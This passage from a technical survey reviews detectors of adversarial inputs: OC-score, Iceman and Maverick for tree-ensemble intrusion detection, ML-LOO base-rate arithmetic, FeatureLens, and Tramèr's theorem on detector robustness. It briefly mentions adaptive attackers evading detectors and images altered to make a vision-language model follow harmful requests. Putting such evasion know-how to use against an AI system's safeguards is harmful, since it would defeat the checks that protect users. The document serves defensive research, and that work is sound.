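Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared the OC-score with their own detector, Iceman, when they introduced it in 2024. Iceman is based on regions where a small change could flip the prediction. On four intrusion detection datasets, where a model labels network traffic as malicious or benign, the OC-score had AUCs of 0.50, 0.99, 1.00 and 0.38, while Iceman had at least 0.98 on all four.

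These AUCs probably don't measure what Devos and colleagues measured. On the first dataset, the OC-score had an accuracy of 0.50, with 100% of positives and 33% of negatives correct. Those figures fit together only if a quarter of the test inputs were positive:

$$0.25 \times 1.00 + 0.75 \times 0.33 \approx 0.50$$

Half of the test inputs were adversarial, so "positive" can't mean "adversarial". It seems to mean "malicious". If so, the test measured how often traffic was labeled correctly after the detector corrected the model.

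The OC-score still performed poorly. With it, accuracy was 50% on the first dataset and 56% on the fourth. The undefended model would have been right about half the time, because it classified unaltered traffic almost perfectly and, by definition, got the adversarial examples wrong. Iceman may have had an advantage, because its regions depend on an assumed limit on the attacker's changes, and the test attacks apparently used the same limit.

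In *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later measured a perfect AUC of 1.000 for the OC-score on two datasets. One contains messages recorded inside a 2021 Genesis, and the other, from a 2019 Ford, is the dataset where the OC-score had done worst. The random forest for the Ford data had 254 trees, up from 25 in the earlier test. A larger ensemble gives the OC-score more leaves to compare, which could explain the improvement. The attacks also differed, because this time the researchers designed them on a separate model trained on other data.

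Neither test included the leave-one-out score. The evidence for its weakness on trees therefore still comes mainly from Devos and colleagues.

### How long does each check take?

In their 2022 study, Devos and colleagues measured the average time per input on an ordinary processor, shown in the table. Ambiguity took between 0.02 and 0.04 milliseconds on every dataset.

| Dataset | Features | Examples | Leave-one-out | OC-score | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor |
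|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phoneme | 5 | 5,400 | 0.064 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| covtype | 54 | 581,000 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.035 | 7.2 |
| webspam | 254 | 350,000 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.060 | 5.6 |
| mnist2v4 | 784 | 13,800 | 1.5 | 0.022 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The leave-one-out score takes longer to compute as the number of features grows, but the increase is less than proportional. The digits have 157 times as many features as phoneme but took 24 times as long, probably because each check has some fixed overhead. The OC-score's computation time depends on the number of trees and stored examples. The OC-score was about 70 times faster than the leave-one-out score on the digits, but more than three times slower on covtype.

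Storing fewer examples speeds up the OC-score with little effect on detection. In the 2023 study, Devos and colleagues kept a random tenth of the covtype examples, which cut the time by 97% and hardly changed the AUC.

Speed matters most in systems such as cars, where a detector may have only 0.112 milliseconds to check each message. With its full set of stored examples, the OC-score took 6.3 milliseconds on the Ford data and 31.5 on the Genesis data. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani therefore built Maverick, which replaces the search through stored examples with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. They trained it on the leaf lists of normal examples, so a list that it reproduces badly is suspicious. Maverick took 0.074 milliseconds on the Ford data and 0.056 on the Genesis data, and its AUC was at least 0.997 in every run.

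They describe Maverick as mathematically equivalent to the OC-score, but their proof concerns the distance to the nearest stored list and doesn't guarantee that the autoencoder's reproduction will be close to that list. The evidence that Maverick can replace the OC-score therefore comes from these two datasets.

### How many alarms are real?

Most experiments use test sets with many attacks, often half of the inputs. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks the detector catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

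$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

ML-LOO caught 33% of Carlini–Wagner attacks on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet at a 1% false-alarm rate. If a service received a million images and one in 1,000 was an attack, the detector would catch 330 of the 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag 9,990 of the 999,000 normal images. Only about 3% of its 10,320 alarms would be real attacks.

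| Share of inputs that are attacks | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 165,000 | 5,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 33,000 | 9,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 330 | 9,990 | 3% |

Catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 9%. If the catch rate stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.033% for half the alarms to be real. The ML-LOO experiment used 1,000 normal test images, too few to measure a rate that low, since it would produce less than one false alarm on average.

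The AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't reveal this problem. Devos and colleagues varied the mix from one to ten normal inputs per attack, and the OC-score's AUC stayed fairly stable.

Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. Sending about 1% of images to a slower automatic check may be practical, but having people review 10,320 images to find 330 attacks may not be. Devos and colleagues suggest that the model could make no prediction for flagged images, and acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice.

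### Other models and unfamiliar attacks

Other detectors, like ML-LOO, are less accurate on attacks missing from their training data. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image detectors on one type of attack and tested them on others. Two existing detectors were 90% to 99% accurate on familiar attacks, but averaged only 83% to 86% on unfamiliar ones.

Their own detector, FeatureLens, does not use the attacked model. It classifies images using 51 measurements, such as the strength of fine detail and the direction of edges. Its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks ranged from 86% to 99.6%. Accuracy was lowest when they trained it on the Carlini–Wagner attack and tested it on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial photographs. The AUC in that test was still 0.992, which means the detector ranked the images almost perfectly, so most of its errors must have come from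 a threshold that did not suit the new attack.

FeatureLens also detected larger changes better than smaller ones, unlike the leave-one-out score on XGBoost. On images altered to make a vision-language model follow harmful requests, its accuracy rose from 87% when each pixel could change by up to 16/255 to 98% when there was no limit. Larger alterations leave more traces in the image itself, even if they make the model more confident.

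Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues found in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS* that a detector's success on sensor data can depend heavily on the model it protects. One method rounds each feature to one of 16 levels and flags the input if the model's prediction changes enough. On measurements from a simulated clean room, its F1 score was about 0.79 for XGBoost but 0.14 for a random forest. The leave-one-out score showed a similar difference between models on the webspam data.

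They also compared detectors that had seen attacks in training with detectors that had not. Isolation forests, which had not, had F1 scores of only 0.33 to 0.42 on the clean-room data and a dataset of electric-vehicle charging sessions. A boosted-tree detector trained on two types of attack scored 0.93 to 0.99 on all four types in the test. But all four attacks use gradients from the same substitute neural network, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation.

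High scores in this experiment may also partly reflect recognising tampering, whether or not it fools the model. Changes of up to 0.01 lowered one model's detection rate for anomalous charging sessions only from 92.1% to 91.8%. Almost none of these altered inputs changed the model's answer, so most were not adversarial examples in the sense used here.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the experiments above use attacks designed to fool the model but not the detector. Their results are optimistic because a determined attacker may try to fool both. Tramèr (2021) reports in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that later evaluations completely broke many published detectors that had seemed effective. The leave-one-out score on a network's output also seemed effective until later evaluation broke it.

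Tramèr also proved a theorem that helps identify implausible claims. He calls a detector robust on an input $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon$. Anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within $\epsilon/2$ without rejecting any.

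The classifier works as follows. Suppose it receives an altered input $\hat{x}$ that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search must succeed, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ it finds must have the correct label, because

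$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$$

and the detector never accepts a wrongly labelled input within $\epsilon$ of $x$.

For example, suppose an input has one feature with an original value of 0.50, and $\epsilon$ is 0.10. An attacker changes the value to 0.55, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches between 0.50 and 0.60. Every value in that range is within 0.10 of the original, so any value the detector accepts has the right label.

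The reverse also holds. Given a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$, one can build a detector robust up to $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within $\epsilon/2$. If this detector accepted a wrongly labelled input within $\epsilon$ of $x$, the point halfway between them would also have the wrong label. But that point is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right.

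By the theorem, a detector said to be robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel would yield a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. The best known result at the time was about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed, although none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough.

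The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. A fast detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were slow, because the search for an accepted input may be impractically slow. Tramèr is sceptical because researchers know of no way to use extra computation to make classifiers more robust, and evidence suggests that a shortage of training data is the main limit. His construction needs no more data than the detector did.

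The theorem doesn't contradict ML-LOO's high AUCs either, because they measure its performance against particular attacks, while robustness in Tramèr's sense covers every possible change within the limit. A detector can catch nearly all the examples from one attack and still miss others equally close to the original.

### Guarantees about attributions

An attacker can sometimes change a model's prediction while leaving its explanation almost the same, which would defeat a detector that relies on attributions. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a limit on how well an attacker can hide altered features, but only for models that classify many random selections of $k$ features from the same input, with the other features masked, and take a majority vote.

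In this voting method, a feature's attribution is the share of the selections containing it that vote for the final label, divided by the total number of features. An attacker can change a selection's vote only if that selection contains an altered feature. Changing the majority therefore tends to raise the altered features' attributions for the new label.

A five-word review has ten possible selections of two words. Before the attack, two selections vote "positive". The attacker replaces one word, which appears in four selections, and all four switch to "positive". That makes six positive votes out of ten, so the label changes. The replaced word's attribution for the new label is $(4/4)/5 = 0.2$. If the two original positive votes came from selections with no word in common, each of the other four words now appears in four selections, two of which vote "positive", so its attribution is $(2/4)/5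 = 0.1$.

Wang and Jia's theorem guarantees that if an attack changes the label of a given input by altering no more than a set number of features, at least a certain number of the altered features will be among the highest-ranked ones. The guarantee gets stronger as the method reports more features and weaker as the attacker can alter more. It doesn't cover leave-one-out attribution on an ordinary neural network or tree ensemble.

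On film reviews whose label an attack had changed, deleting the 10% of words that the method ranked highest changed the label again in 98% of cases, compared with 84.5% when Shapley values were used to rank the words. Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for a single model because using the full vote would have taken too long.

The theorem narrows down where to look for altered words once there is reason to suspect an attack. An operator still needs another test to decide whether an attack has taken place, because every review has some highest-ranked words, even if nobody has altered it.
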